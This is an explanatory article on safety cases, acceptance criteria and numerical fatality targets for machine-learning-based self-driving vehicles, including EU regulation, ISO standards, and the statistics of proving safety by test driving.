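# Safety Cases and Numerical Safety Targets for Self-Driving Vehicles That Use Machine Learning

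## What has to be shown before a car may drive itself

A self-driving vehicle is one with an automated driving system (ADS), the hardware and software that together perform the whole driving task while the system is active, including steering, braking, watching the road and reacting to what happens on it. Such vehicles already carry paying passengers. Waymo, the American company that leads the robotaxi business, had covered more than 200 million miles without a human driver by August 2026, according to Axios' *Waymo says there's no AI shortcut to self-driving* (2026).

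Before a self-driving vehicle goes on the road, someone has to show that it is safe enough. Engineers have long done this for parts such as brakes and airbags by writing down what the part must do and then checking that it does it. Much of an automated driving system (ADS) is hard to check this way, because it learned its behaviour from data instead of following rules that someone wrote. Developers therefore rely on structured arguments that the vehicle is safe, called safety cases, and sometimes add a numerical limit on how often it may cause harm. People still disagree about what such a limit can be used to prove about a vehicle that learned to drive.

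### One trip through the system

A robotaxi's sensors record its surroundings continuously. According to Waymo's *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026), lidar (a laser scanner) captures three-dimensional shape, cameras pick up the text of signs and the colour of traffic lights, and radar tracks speed and still works in heavy rain, fog or dust. Perception software turns these readings into a description of the scene, which might include a cyclist, a parked van and a red light. Prediction estimates what each road user will do over the next few seconds. Planning chooses a trajectory (a path and a speed along it), and control converts the trajectory into commands to the steering, motor and brakes. The car repeats these steps throughout the drive.

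*Framework for Automated Driving System Safety* (2020), a consultation document from the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), lists only four functions: sensing, perception, planning and control. It includes prediction in planning. It helps to treat prediction separately, because a car can see a pedestrian clearly and still drive into danger if it wrongly predicts where the pedestrian is going.

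Early self-driving systems used machine learning for separate tasks. One small model detected pedestrians, another read traffic lights, and a programmer decided what to record about each object, such as a vehicle's type, its speed and whether its turn signal was on. Today learned components handle most of the steps from sensor data to trajectory. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) describes three large ones, which together cover perception, prediction and planning. The first fuses camera, lidar and radar data into objects and other features of the scene. The second is a vision-language model, which processes images and text together. Waymo trained it with the help of Google's Gemini to handle rare scenes, such as a burning vehicle beside a lane that is physically clear. The third uses the output of both to predict what other road users will do and generate the car's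 trajectory. A separate layer then checks each proposed trajectory against physical limits and traffic law before the car follows it. Waymo describes this layer as AI-based too, so it also needs its own safety argument.

An end-to-end system goes further, using a single trained model that takes in sensor data and outputs driving decisions. Axios names Tesla, Wayve and Waabi as companies developing such systems. Engineers also use "end-to-end" to describe a way of training, which causes some confusion. In an interview cited in Understanding AI's *Waymo and Tesla’s self-driving systems are more similar than people think*, Dragomir Anguelov of Waymo says that a network can have separate modules and still learn as a whole, with error signals passing back from the last module to the first. Waymo's network learns this way, but it is not end-to-end in the sense used here, because it also identifies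 objects and road elements as intermediate outputs that engineers can inspect.

Engineers can use those intermediate products as evidence of safety. If they know what was on the street, they can compare it with the perception module's list of objects and count the misses without waiting for a crash. With a single model that has no such outputs, they have to judge mainly by its driving. Waymo's head of onboard software told Axios that pure end-to-end systems do not meet the company's safety bar at its scale of operation. Waymo has a commercial interest in saying so, as Axios points out, and the dispute is unresolved. Understanding AI also found a "safety expert sub-system" in Wayve's own diagram of its supposedly single network, so the two approaches may differ less in practice than either side's marketing suggests.

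### Risk, and what counts as little enough of it

Every claim about the safety of an automated driving system (ADS) holds only for certain conditions. The operational design domain (ODD) is the set of roads, speeds, weather and other conditions in which the developer intends the ADS to work. An ADS may be safe on dry city streets by day but unsafe on a snowy mountain pass. A developer who leaves the pass out of the ODD does not have to show that the ADS is safe there, but the car must then detect when it is about to leave the ODD.

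Some danger always remains inside the ODD. ISO (2022), the international standards organisation, defines risk as the combination of how probable a harm is and how severe it would be. FAME's *Residual risk* (2024), an entry in a European glossary of automated mobility, defines residual risk as the risk left once the developer has put all safety measures in place. Nobody demands that it be zero, but most standards and rules require the absence of unreasonable risk, which ISO defines as risk that people judge unacceptable in a given context under "valid societal moral concepts". No instrument can measure whether a risk is unreasonable, so two honest engineers with the same crash data can disagree about it. Much of the argument over self-driving cars is about who makes this judgement and what standard they use. For instance, UN News (2026) reports that the UN rules of 2026 require an ADS to match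 or exceed a competent human driver.

To make the judgement usable, a developer turns it into an acceptance criterion, the condition under which the remaining risk counts as acceptable. A validation target is the test result that would show the criterion is met. For example, using invented figures, the operator of a fleet of driverless vans might study crash statistics and set a criterion of at most one injury crash per million kilometres, over all the driving the vans will ever do. Its validation target might be a trial of one million kilometres with no injury crash. This target is weak because, if crashes occur independently at a steady rate, vans twice as dangerous as the criterion allows would still pass about one time in seven (e⁻² ≈ 0.135). A trial on quiet suburban roads would also mislead, however long it lasted, because it would leave out the vans' driving elsewhere.

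Criteria need not be numerical. ISO also allows "as low as reasonably practicable" as a criterion, and gives the example of a lane-keeping system that nudges the steering when it should not. A developer might accept a nudge no stronger than a gust of side wind, which drivers are known to cope with. One criterion may also need several validation targets.

### A safety case in miniature

A safety case combines these pieces. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a documented, structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is acceptably safe in a given context of operation. It consists of claims (statements that are true or false), evidence (test results, data, analyses) and arguments (rules that link the evidence to the claims). A real safety case for an ADS covers a great many hazards, but the example below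 covers only one, on dry city streets, again with invented figures.

| Part | Content |
|---|---|
| Top claim | The ADS does not hit a pedestrian who steps out from between parked cars 7 metres or more ahead. |
| Sub-claim 1 | Beside parked cars, the ADS never drives faster than 30 km/h. |
| Sub-claim 2 | The ADS brakes at 8 m/s² within 0.3 seconds of a pedestrian coming into view. |
| Argument | At 30 km/h the car covers 2.5 metres in 0.3 seconds and another 4.3 metres while braking. It stops after 6.8 metres, short of the pedestrian. |
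| Evidence | For sub-claim 1, speed logs from road trials. For sub-claim 2, track tests in which dummies move out from behind parked vans. |
| Doubt | All the dummies were upright adults. The perception model may need longer to detect a crouching child. |

If the car takes 0.8 seconds to detect and react to the child, it travels 6.7 metres before the brakes engage and hits the child at about 29 km/h. The speed logs and arithmetic are still correct, and the track tests still took place, but sub-claim 2 is false for children, so the top claim fails too. A good safety case states such doubts openly so that somebody can test them.

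The top claim excludes pedestrians who step out less than 7 metres ahead of the car, which leaves a clear residual risk. The stopping-distance calculation cannot determine whether that risk is reasonable.

### Two legal routes to the road

Countries differ in who must be convinced. Under type approval, which the European Union uses for all new vehicles, an authority must approve a type of vehicle before anyone may sell it. A UN agreement of 1958 lets countries recognise each other's approvals. A draft regulation that the United Nations (2026) circulated in July 2026 would bring ADS under that agreement, but it is not yet in force. Under self-certification, the American system, the manufacturer declares that the vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and the regulator investigates defects and requires remedies afterwards. Both systems were built around tests with a fixed procedure and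 a clear pass mark, and such tests are less suited to driving. The European Union has responded by requiring manufacturers of fully automated vehicles to show in documents, as well as in tests, that the ADS is free of unreasonable safety risks, because the systems are so complex. In 2020, NHTSA said that a performance standard for ADS might be premature, because a rule based on the wrong measure could give an unreliable sense of security.

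### What changes when the software is learned

Conventional vehicle software starts from requirements. Engineers break each requirement into smaller ones until a programmer can turn it into code, then test each piece of code, each subsystem and finally the vehicle against the requirement at its level. A diagram of this process forms a V. With a learned component, engineers choose a network, training data and a measure of success, and an automatic procedure adjusts the network's parameters until the score is good, so no one writes the steps from input to output.

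The difficulty starts at the top of the V, with the requirement. "Detect every pedestrian" is incomplete without a definition of a pedestrian. Defining one as an upright figure between one and two metres tall would exclude a toddler, a person in a wheelchair and a mechanic kneeling beside a flat tyre. Developers use learning here because they can't write a complete definition, and in practice they use a large set of labelled images instead. A tester can try the detector on more images but has no complete definition to check it against. The same problem applies to driving as a whole, which Waymo's co-chief executive Dmitri Dolgov told Understanding AI is not a task where "you can just enumerate a set of variables" that suffice for doing it well.

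The middle of the V also breaks down with machine learning. In hand-written code, a reviewer can find the line that makes the car yield and name the requirement behind it. *What's Really Different with AI?* (Nolte, Salem and colleagues, 2025) notes that AI models can have up to trillions of interacting parameters, more than any human can follow, so engineers face what is in effect a black box. The paper also explains why testing nearby cases gives less assurance than it used to. Neural networks are highly nonlinear, which lets them approximate almost any relation between input and output, but also means that a slight change in the input can sometimes change the output a great deal. A detector that finds a pedestrian in one frame may miss the same pedestrian in the next.

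Performance also depends on how closely the road resembles the training data. If the data contain few wheelchairs or no snow, the model may handle either badly even though nothing in the car has broken. ISO calls this sort of hazard a functional insufficiency, to distinguish it from a fault. Its example is an emergency braking system that mistakes a road sign for a vehicle ahead and brakes hard on a highway. A safety argument for a learned component therefore also has to address whether the data are labeled correctly, how often each kind of object appears, and whether the collection covers the ODD.

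A safety case also has to cover software updates. When a programmer changes one function in conventional software, a dependency analysis shows which other parts need retesting. Retraining a neural network, however, can change any of its parameters, and since the same parameters serve many situations, better behaviour at roundabouts may come with worse behaviour at zebra crossings. Lee and colleagues, writing about AI in general, observe that once a system has passed its checks, a classical safety case stays largely fixed until the next design change, whereas AI systems keep changing. They worry especially about models that an outside supplier alters without notice. A company that trains its own driving software is better placed because it decides when to release a new version. Waymo describes a loop in which software flags poor driving, engineers turn those episodes into training data, and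 the retrained system reaches the cars only after a safety review has confirmed the absence of unreasonable risk. Even so, much of the evidence gathered on the old version may not hold for the new one.

The safety researcher Philip Koopman has remarked that machine learning "breaks the Vee", meaning the V-model of development. Nolte and colleagues reply that the open road breaks it too, because developers cannot foresee every situation a car will meet over its lifetime, whether they write its rules by hand or train them. They therefore argue that residual risk can be reduced but never eliminated, and that developers must keep monitoring the fleet after launch and, in severe cases, ground it. Their position paper came out of the German Round Table Autonomous Driving, a forum that the federal transport ministry set up, and the group includes engineers from Mercedes-Benz, MAN and Infineon as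 well as academics.

Their hypothetical worked example also involves a pedestrian hidden between parked cars. An automated car passes the row too fast to stop. They attribute this to the specification, which never mentioned areas hidden from view, so nothing required the car to slow down near one. A hand-written planner built to that specification would fail in the same way. The technology matters only when the engineers repair the gap. They add hidden areas to the specification, and if the perception and planning components are learned, the training set must contain labelled hidden areas.

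The argument is convincing about the origin of the hazard but less reassuring about the repair. In hand-written software, a reviewer can check that the planner contains the new rule about hidden areas, but adding labelled examples to a training set does not guarantee that the trained model will slow down beside a parked van. Nolte and colleagues concede that engineers still lack an established way to translate safety requirements for the whole vehicle into performance measures for its AI components. Until they have one, they must run the trained system past many parked vans and measure how often it slows down.

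## Where numerical safety targets come from

Measuring how often a self-driving car fails to slow down beside a parked van is useful only to someone who knows what rate would be too high. Engineers and regulators most often quote limits of 10⁻⁹, 10⁻⁸ and 10⁻⁷ per hour, but these limits apply to different things. Aviation's 10⁻⁹ and the car industry's 10⁻⁸ are limits on equipment failures. European law suggests, but does not require, a limit of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour.

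### Aviation's one in a billion

The 10⁻⁹ figure goes back to Concorde. The historical appendix to the FAA's *System Design and Analysis* (2024), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, traces the derivation. In the 1960s the British aviation authority put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours. It estimated roughly that a tenth of them came from hazards in the aircraft's systems, and concluded that Concorde's systems should cause fewer than one such accident in ten million hours. Checking that total would have meant analysing every hazard on the aircraft together, which was impractical. The authority therefore assumed that an aircraft has at most a hundred catastrophic failure conditions and gave each an equal share:

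10⁻⁶ × 0.1 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

In older European guidance, *AMJ25.1309 Change15*, the drafters admitted that they had assumed the hundred "arbitrarily".

A catastrophic failure condition is one that would kill two or more people, usually with the loss of the aircraft. Less severe conditions have looser limits, about 10⁻⁷ per flight hour for hazardous ones and 10⁻⁵ for major ones. All these limits supplement an older rule, fail-safe design, under which no single failure may be catastrophic, however unlikely it is. For example, if a jammed valve would bring the aircraft down, it is normally not enough to calculate that the valve will jam only once in ten billion hours. The FAA adds that its values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculation meeting 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can occur. It has kept the Concorde values because aircraft designed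 with both the numbers and the fail-safe rule have had an acceptable record in service.

Software has never had a numerical target of this kind. The FAA applies its probabilities only to "statistically controllable" hazards, and it distinguishes a failure, in which a part stops working as intended, from an error, such as a mistake in the requirements or the design. Engineers can find the errors in a simple system by testing it exhaustively, but they may be unable even to list all the states a complex system can enter. The FAA therefore accepts development assurance, a planned programme for finding and correcting errors that must be more rigorous where a malfunction would do more harm. For software it recognises DO-178, an industry standard for the development process, so flight-control software enters service with a record of how people built and checked it but without a failure rate.

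### The car industry's 10⁻⁸

Carmakers follow a similar division in ISO 26262, the standard for hazards caused by malfunctioning electrical and electronic systems. Engineers rate each hazard by how severe the harm could be, how often the car is in a situation where the hazard matters, and how easily the people involved could avoid the harm. The ratings determine an integrity level from A to D, with D the strictest. At level D, random hardware failures should violate a safety goal, such as "the car must not steer by itself", less than once per 100 million hours (10⁻⁸ per hour). Engineers can calculate this rate because they have failure rates for chips, connectors and other parts.

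Software at level D must meet the most demanding set of design rules, reviews and tests, but again the standard sets no failure rate for it. *Risk Management Core* (2023) points out that the standard neither states the accepted risk behind its levels nor quantifies how much risk its measures remove. The 10⁻⁸ figure therefore can't be converted into a number of crashes or deaths. It also leaves out every hazard that arises while the hardware is working, so an ADS could meet the limit and still fail to detect a pedestrian every day.

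### Four ways to choose a target

A separate standard, ISO 21448, covers hazards from functional insufficiencies, but it sets no universal numerical target. *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (Betschinske, Schrimpf and colleagues, 2025) lists the four rationales the standard offers for setting an acceptance criterion: positive risk balance, GAMAB, ALARP and minimum endogenous mortality. Each compares the vehicle's risk with a benchmark, and developers may use other rationales if they can justify them.

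**Positive risk balance** requires the ADS to cause less harm than the human driving it replaces:

risk with the ADS < risk with human drivers, on the same roads and in the same conditions

ISO 21448 has an example for automatic emergency braking that works this way, though the standard does not name the rationale. The system must not brake without cause more often than human drivers cause rear-end collisions. Engineers divide the distance all vehicles drive in a year by the number of rear-end collisions. If, hypothetically, vehicles drove 500 billion km and had 250,000 such collisions, there would be one per 2 million km, so the system could brake without cause at most once in that distance. A safety factor of two would make it once in 4 million km. Betschinske and colleagues note that the benchmark is strict because most braking without cause leads to no crash, but lenient because the system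 cannot prevent every rear-end collision counted in the benchmark.

*State of the Art Study of the Safety Argumentation Frameworks* (2023) links the growing interest in this criterion to a German ethics commission's recommendations of June 2017. The criterion's weakness is that "human driving" can mean several things. An industry white paper quoted in *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) uses the average human driver, which includes drunk and exhausted drivers. Op den Camp and de Gelder (2025), in *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems*, compare the ADS with a state-of-the-art vehicle driven by a human, which is a harder standard to beat. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) mentions unimpaired drivers as another possible reference. It also warns against using a national fatality rate for a vehicle that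 works only in certain places, and against overlooking a shift of risk towards pedestrians and cyclists. A later section discusses whether such a shift could ever be ethically acceptable.

**GAMAB**, from the French for "globally at least as good", comes from railway engineering. A new system must be at least as safe overall as the comparable system already in use:

overall risk of the new system ≤ overall risk of the existing system

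A railway replacing its signalling can compare the new system with the old one, but the first driverless taxi service in a city has no predecessor. Its developer has to use human-driven taxis as the baseline, which makes the rule almost the same as positive risk balance. Later versions can be compared with earlier ones, but then a poor first fleet sets an easy benchmark for the second. The word "globally" in the rule also lets a designer offset more deaths in one group with fewer in another.

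**ALARP**, "as low as reasonably practicable", requires the developer to keep reducing risk until a further reduction would cost grossly more than it is worth. As a formula, a developer may leave out a measure only if

cost of the measure > disproportion factor × value of the harm it would prevent

Suppose that 10,000 vehicles will each run for 30,000 hours and that the expected rate is one death per 10 million hours, which makes 30 deaths. An extra sensor would prevent three of them. At €1,500 per vehicle it would cost €15 million, or €5 million per life. If the authority values preventing a death at €4 million and uses a disproportion factor of three, the limit is €12 million per life and the developer must fit the sensor. At €6,000 per vehicle the cost is €20 million per life and the developer may leave it out. (All these figures are invented.)

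The answer thus depends on two numbers that someone has to choose. ALARP alone sets no upper limit on risk, so a dangerous vehicle can pass if every remaining safety measure is expensive. The developer also has to know how much harm a measure would prevent. According to *Finding Critical Scenarios for Automated Driving Systems* (2021), ISO 26262 provides a way to control the risk from faults, but estimating the risk from functional insufficiencies is still a research problem. Data on human driving may not help much, because automated vehicles behave differently and so get into different situations.

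**Minimum endogenous mortality** starts from the risk of death that people already bear from technology. Railway engineers took the age group with the lowest death rate, children of 5 to 15, and used a figure of 2 × 10⁻⁴ deaths per person per year. A new system must not add noticeably to it. Assuming that a person is exposed to about twenty technical systems, they allowed each one a twentieth:

2 × 10⁻⁴ ÷ 20 = 10⁻⁵ deaths per person per year

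The figure of twenty is as much a convention as aviation's hundred failure conditions, and child mortality in rich countries has fallen since engineers settled on the reference rate. Converting the result into a limit for a vehicle also requires knowing how long each person is exposed. The limit is 10⁻⁷ per hour for someone who spends 100 hours a year in robotaxis, but 2 × 10⁻⁸ for a commuter who spends 500 hours. The rule limits the risk to each person but not the total number of deaths. In a city of ten million people who all bear the permitted risk, it would allow a hundred deaths a year.

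### The footnote behind 10⁻⁷

The best-known number for automated driving is in a footnote to the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the type approval of fully automated vehicles. The main text requires the manufacturer to define its own acceptance criteria, taking into account, where available, existing accident data, the performance of competently and carefully driven manual vehicles, and the state of the art in technology.

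The footnote to the words "existing accident data" gives, as an example, "an indicative aggregated acceptance criteria of 10⁻⁷ fatalities per hour of operation", which a manufacturer could consider when bringing an ADS to market for comparable transport services and situations. It describes the underlying data only as current accident data on buses, coaches, trucks and cars in the EU. The footnote also permits other metrics and methods if the manufacturer can demonstrate that they lead to an absence of unreasonable risk compared with similar services in the same operational domain.

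The European Commission defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk higher than that of a manually driven vehicle in comparable services and situations within the operational design domain, which makes human driving the legal benchmark. This definition is narrower than ISO's, which appeals to society's moral concepts. *A Review of Conceptualizations of Safety and Risk* (2025) describes the Commission's choice as a minor weakness, because it remains unclear how a manufacturer could deal with anything beyond net accident statistics.

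The Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, has published voluntary guidance on the regulation. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Dona and colleagues, 2024) calls the footnote "merely one example" of how to use accident data. It stresses that the regulation prescribes no criterion, metric or approach, and that a manufacturer may use any metric, "both qualitative and quantitative". It interprets the number as deaths among the road users involved in accidents, per hour of vehicle operation, and suggests deaths per kilometre, deaths per trip or involvement in fatal accidents as alternatives. It says the 10⁻⁷ figure comes from aggregated EU accident data but doesn't show the calculation, so outsiders can't check which years the figure covers, how it weights buses against cars, or how the hours were estimated.

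Ciuffo and colleagues acknowledge that an average over the whole transport system does not reflect a particular use, vehicle type or ODD. It also does not separate competent and careful drivers from everybody else, and drivers involved in fatal crashes are especially unrepresentative. They suggest that a manufacturer could make up for these gaps with a more ambitious threshold, and that tightening the criteria over time may be good practice. They accept expert judgement where no data on a truly comparable service exist.

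Meeting an overall number would not be enough for approval. *Interpretation of EU Regulation 2022/1426* (Ciuffo, Reich and colleagues, 2025) explains that the regulation requires both an overall validation target and evidence that risk does not increase in any safety-relevant scenario. The footnote still applies, since *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (European Commission, 2026) amended other parts of the text. The amendment added requirements for automated valet parking that do not use a rate. The car must avoid all collisions with road users or obstacles that cut in, cross or stand in its path.

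### What 10⁻⁷ per hour means on the road

Road statistics usually count deaths per distance, so comparing them with the footnote requires an average speed:

deaths per km = deaths per hour ÷ average speed in km/h

At 40 km/h, the European figure of 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour equals 2.5 deaths per billion km, or about 0.4 per 100 million miles. That is roughly a third of the US rate, which was about 1.2 per 100 million miles in 2024 and closer to 1.1 in 2025. The equivalent rate per mile is lower at higher speeds and higher at lower speeds.

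| Average speed | Possible use | Deaths per billion km | Deaths per 100 million miles |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 km/h | Shuttle in a pedestrian district | 6.7 | 1.07 |
| 25 km/h | Robotaxi in a dense city | 4.0 | 0.64 |
| 40 km/h | Robotaxi in a spread-out city | 2.5 | 0.40 |
| 80 km/h | Truck between two depots | 1.25 | 0.20 |
| 110 km/h | Car on a motorway | 0.9 | 0.15 |

The same hourly limit allows the slow shuttle to cause seven times as many deaths per kilometre as the motorway car. The number of deaths allowed per kilometre also depends on which hours count as "operation". If a robotaxi spends half its active time waiting at the kerb and the operator counts those hours, its average speed halves and the number allowed doubles.

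The same limit can also be much stricter in one ODD than in another because death rates differ between types of road. Suppose that human drivers cause 1.5 deaths per billion km on a country's motorways and 6 on its rural roads (invented figures). At 110 km/h on the motorway, the 10⁻⁷ limit allows about 0.9 deaths per billion km, so the ADS must be about 1.7 times as safe as human drivers. At 70 km/h on the rural road, it allows about 1.4, so the ADS must be about four times as safe.

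The target also depends on which existing service is used for comparison. Ciuffo and colleagues pair shuttles with buses, robotaxis with taxis, and automated trucks between logistics hubs with ordinary trucks. An hourly limit per vehicle does not reflect how many people the vehicle carries. If an operator replaces one large bus with five small shuttles that each just meet a limit of 10⁻⁷ per hour, the shuttles together may cause five deaths in ten million hours of service, where a bus at the same limit could cause one. The shuttle service is then five times as dangerous per passenger as the bus, although every shuttle meets the limit.

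The US rate is also not directly comparable with the 10⁻⁷ limit if deaths are counted according to the Joint Research Centre's reading. A national rate counts each death once and divides by the distance that all vehicles drive. Under the Centre's reading, a fleet operator counts every death in any crash that involves one of its vehicles. When two cars collide and one person dies, the national statistics record one death, but each car's operator would record one, making two in total. Counting human drivers' crashes in the same way would therefore raise their rate and widen the gap between it and the limit.

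A fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each operate for 5,000 hours a year would exactly meet the limit with five deaths a year. A single vehicle running day and night would take more than 1,100 years to accumulate ten million hours, so such a rate is hard to demonstrate.

### Can a design fault have a probability?

A fatality rate for a whole vehicle includes deaths from worn-out parts and deaths from bad design. Engineers have long disagreed about whether design failures should be given a probability at all. These failures are systematic, meaning they recur whenever the same conditions recur. Software does not wear out, and it does the same thing each time it gets the same input in the same internal state. Some engineers conclude that a software fault is either present or not, and that a statement such as "this program fails once in 10⁸ hours" wrongly treats a design mistake like wear. On this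 view, engineers should find the mistake and remove it, which is how both aviation and ISO 26262 treat software.

Bev Littlewood, a British researcher on software reliability, and colleagues reply that the randomness comes from outside the program. The set of inputs on which it fails may be completely fixed, but nobody knows when the world will next supply one of them. The probability of failure is then the probability that an input falls into that set:

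P(failure) = sum of P(x) over all inputs x on which the software fails

If a detector always misses a person kneeling in front of a low sun, and a fleet meets this scene once in every 2 million km, the detector has a failure rate of one per 2 million km, even though its behavior is not random. If the operator moves the fleet to a cloudier city, the rate drops without any change to the software. The rate therefore describes the software and its surroundings together, and a figure measured in one ODD may not hold in another. A second kind of probability expresses an assessor's doubt about whether the fault exists.

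Littlewood and colleagues are right that a deterministic program exposed to unpredictable traffic has a failure rate. The other side's better argument is that this rate may be impossible to find out. Handbooks list the failure rates of resistors, but not the rate of undiscovered mistakes in a new program, and correcting one mistake changes the rate. ISO 21448 has in effect accepted the probabilistic view. Its example for needless emergency braking, as Betschinske and colleagues describe it, uses a Poisson distribution, which assumes that events are independent and occur at a constant average rate. A systematic fault can easily violate those assumptions. If a certain steel bridge makes the system brake, it may do so for every car in the fleet that passes under it, and testing on a route without such a bridge will never reveal the problem.

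Learned components fit Littlewood's description well. A network's parameters are normally fixed after training, so each version mishandles a fixed set of scenes, and traffic determines how often those scenes occur. Engineers can't identify that set by inspecting the parameters, and retraining can change it. They can estimate a miss rate on a collection of labelled images, but that rate applies to the road only if the collection contains each kind of scene about as often as the road does.

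The older alternative to a numerical target is a strict development process, known as development assurance. It is harder to apply to machine learning because it depends on complete and correct requirements, which a learned pedestrian detector does not have. Developers of learned components therefore rely on measured failure rates far more than developers of flight software have had to.

Redundancy reduces risk less when components tend to fail in the same situations. Ciuffo and colleagues accept splitting a target among several insufficiencies that must coincide to cause harm, provided that the system's architecture makes them independent to some degree. Suppose that a camera network and a lidar network each miss one pedestrian in 10,000. If their misses are independent, both miss the same person once in 100 million encounters. If the lidar network also misses a tenth of the people whom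 the camera network misses, perhaps because neither training set contained anyone lying on the road, the joint rate is one in 100,000, which is a thousand times higher. The FAA's rules for aircraft do not allow any single failure to be catastrophic, however low its calculated probability, and the FAA treats multiple failures as a single failure if the applicant cannot show that they are independent.

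## How much driving it would take to prove a target

An operator would need at least 30 million hours of driving without a death to show, by driving alone, that its vehicles cause fewer than 10⁻⁷ deaths per hour, the figure in the European footnote. At an average of 40 km/h, that is 1.2 billion km.

### The rule of three

The calculation assumes that fatal events occur independently and at a constant rate of λ per hour. The chance of driving n hours without one is then e^(−λn). A high rate makes a clean record unlikely, so the operator looks for the rate at which that chance falls to 5%:

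e^(−λn) = 0.05, which gives λ = ln 20 ÷ n ≈ 3 ÷ n

If vehicles drive n hours without an event, the 95% upper bound on the event rate is 3/n per hour, because any higher rate would have produced at least one event with a probability of more than 95%. Setting this bound equal to a target of 10⁻⁷ per hour gives n = 30 million hours.

If someone dies during the trial, the operator can carry on, but it has to drive further. It now uses a rate of 4.74/n, at which the chance of one death or none is 5%.

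| Deaths during the trial | 95% upper bound | Hours needed to show 10⁻⁷ | Distance at 40 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3.00/n | 30 million | 1.2 billion km |
| 1 | 4.74/n | 47 million | 1.9 billion km |
| 2 | 6.30/n | 63 million | 2.5 billion km |
| 3 | 7.75/n | 78 million | 3.1 billion km |

The 95% means that a vehicle exactly at the limit would get through 30 million hours without a death only one time in twenty. It does not mean that a vehicle with a clean record has a 95% probability of being safe enough, because that probability also depends on how plausible its safety was before the trial. Vehicles safer than the limit can also fail. One that is twice as safe would average 1.5 deaths in 30 million hours, and would finish without any only 22% of the time. Even a vehicle ten times as safe as the limit would fail about one trial in four.

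A fleet of 10,000 vehicles that each run for 5,000 hours a year would cover the 30 million hours in about seven months. A test fleet of 100 would need 60 years. So in practice a company can gather this evidence only after it has put the vehicles into mass service, even though it should have the evidence before then.

### Matching and beating human drivers

*Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report by Kalra and Paddock at RAND, an American research institute, made the problem widely known. The report used the 2013 US rate of 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles as its benchmark and assumed that every mile carries the same small, independent chance of a death. Its best-known result is that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles (three divided by the benchmark rate) without a death to show with 95% confidence that its death rate is no higher than the human one. A hundred cars driving day and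 night at 25 mph would take twelve and a half years to drive that far.

Showing that the fleet is better than human drivers takes far longer, because the trial must distinguish between two similar rates. If the vehicles are 20% safer, a trial of about 5 billion miles would have only a 50% chance of finding a statistically significant difference. An 80% chance would require 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars 518 years. For an improvement of 5%, the distance is 215 billion miles.

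Targets for less severe events take much less driving to prove. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles, so 3.9 million miles without an injury would be enough to show parity. They have 190 reported crashes over the same distance, so parity would take 1.6 million miles without a reported crash. Showing a 20% improvement would take 161 million miles for injuries and 65 million for crashes.

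Kalra and Paddock consider their figures optimistic. They treated the human rate as exactly known, although many crashes go unreported, and as fixed, although the death rate fell from 1.73 to 1.09 per 100 million miles between 1994 and 2013. *Automated Driving System Safety* (2020) criticizes RAND, Mobileye and Volvo for relying on a bell curve, which is inaccurate when crashes are few. This hardly affects the 5-billion-mile figure, because 43 deaths would be expected over that distance and an exact calculation adds only two or three per cent. The error is serious for large improvements. For a vehicle 90% safer than human drivers, RAND's formula for statistical significance gives about 31 million miles, but even a perfect vehicle would need at least 275 million to show that it was as safe as human drivers.

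Kalra and Paddock concluded that developers cannot "drive their way to safety" before launch. After launch, a fleet of 10,000 cars would cover 275 million miles in about six and a half weeks and 11 billion in just over five years. RAND's *With Driverless Cars, How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (2016) therefore warned that it might be impossible to gauge safety accurately until a great many of the vehicles were on the road. Waymo's cars have already driven 200 million miles, which is close to 275 million, but they used many versions of its software. A later section looks at that record.

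### An older argument about aircraft

Butler and Finelli of NASA had reached a similar conclusion about software in 1993, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. They considered a system allowed a 10⁻⁹ probability of failure on a ten-hour flight, which implies a mean time to failure of ten billion hours. Observing one failure would take, on average, 1.1 million years with one copy of the system and 114 years with 10,000 copies.

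They then asked whether developers could do better by finding bugs, fixing them and extrapolating the trend in the failure rate. In one experimental program, the chance of failure per input was 0.98 after the first fix and 0.0008 after the sixth. If that trend continued, programmers would have to remove 23 bugs to reach the target, and finding the last one would take about 340,000 years of running the program.

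Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked what a clean record implies about the future. Suppose an observer with no prior opinion has watched a system run for t₀ hours without a failure. The chance that it will survive another t hours is then

t₀ ÷ (t₀ + t)

After a thousand hours without a failure, the odds of another thousand are even. To have even odds of a billion failure-free hours, an observer must first watch a billion. A short trial therefore cannot support a large claim unless the observer largely believed the claim already. In the paper's example, someone who wants even odds of a million failure-free hours but will test for only a thousand must essentially start out believing that the system will run for a million hours without failing.

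The development team's past success is weak grounds for such a belief. If the team's last n projects all succeeded, an observer with no other information should put the chance that the next one will succeed at (n + 1) ÷ (n + 2). After five successes, that chance is only 6 in 7.

These arguments apply only partly to cars. Butler and Finelli thought that developers could rarely afford to test more than ten copies of a system, whereas a robotaxi company can run thousands. The European figure of 10⁻⁷ per hour is also at the edge of the range they called ultrareliable. In *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, Littlewood and Strigini (2011) stood by their earlier argument but denied having set a fixed numerical limit. They wrote that what anyone can show depends on the system, the evidence and the funds available for testing.

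### Starting from a stated belief

Bayesian statistics can combine a prior belief with the results of driving, but it normally requires a probability distribution over every possible failure rate. Nobody can justify that much detail, and when a trial produces few or no deaths, the invented detail can determine the result. Conservative Bayesian inference, which Littlewood, Strigini, Bishop and others developed for systems such as nuclear protection, uses only the prior beliefs that assessors can defend and assumes the worst about the rest.

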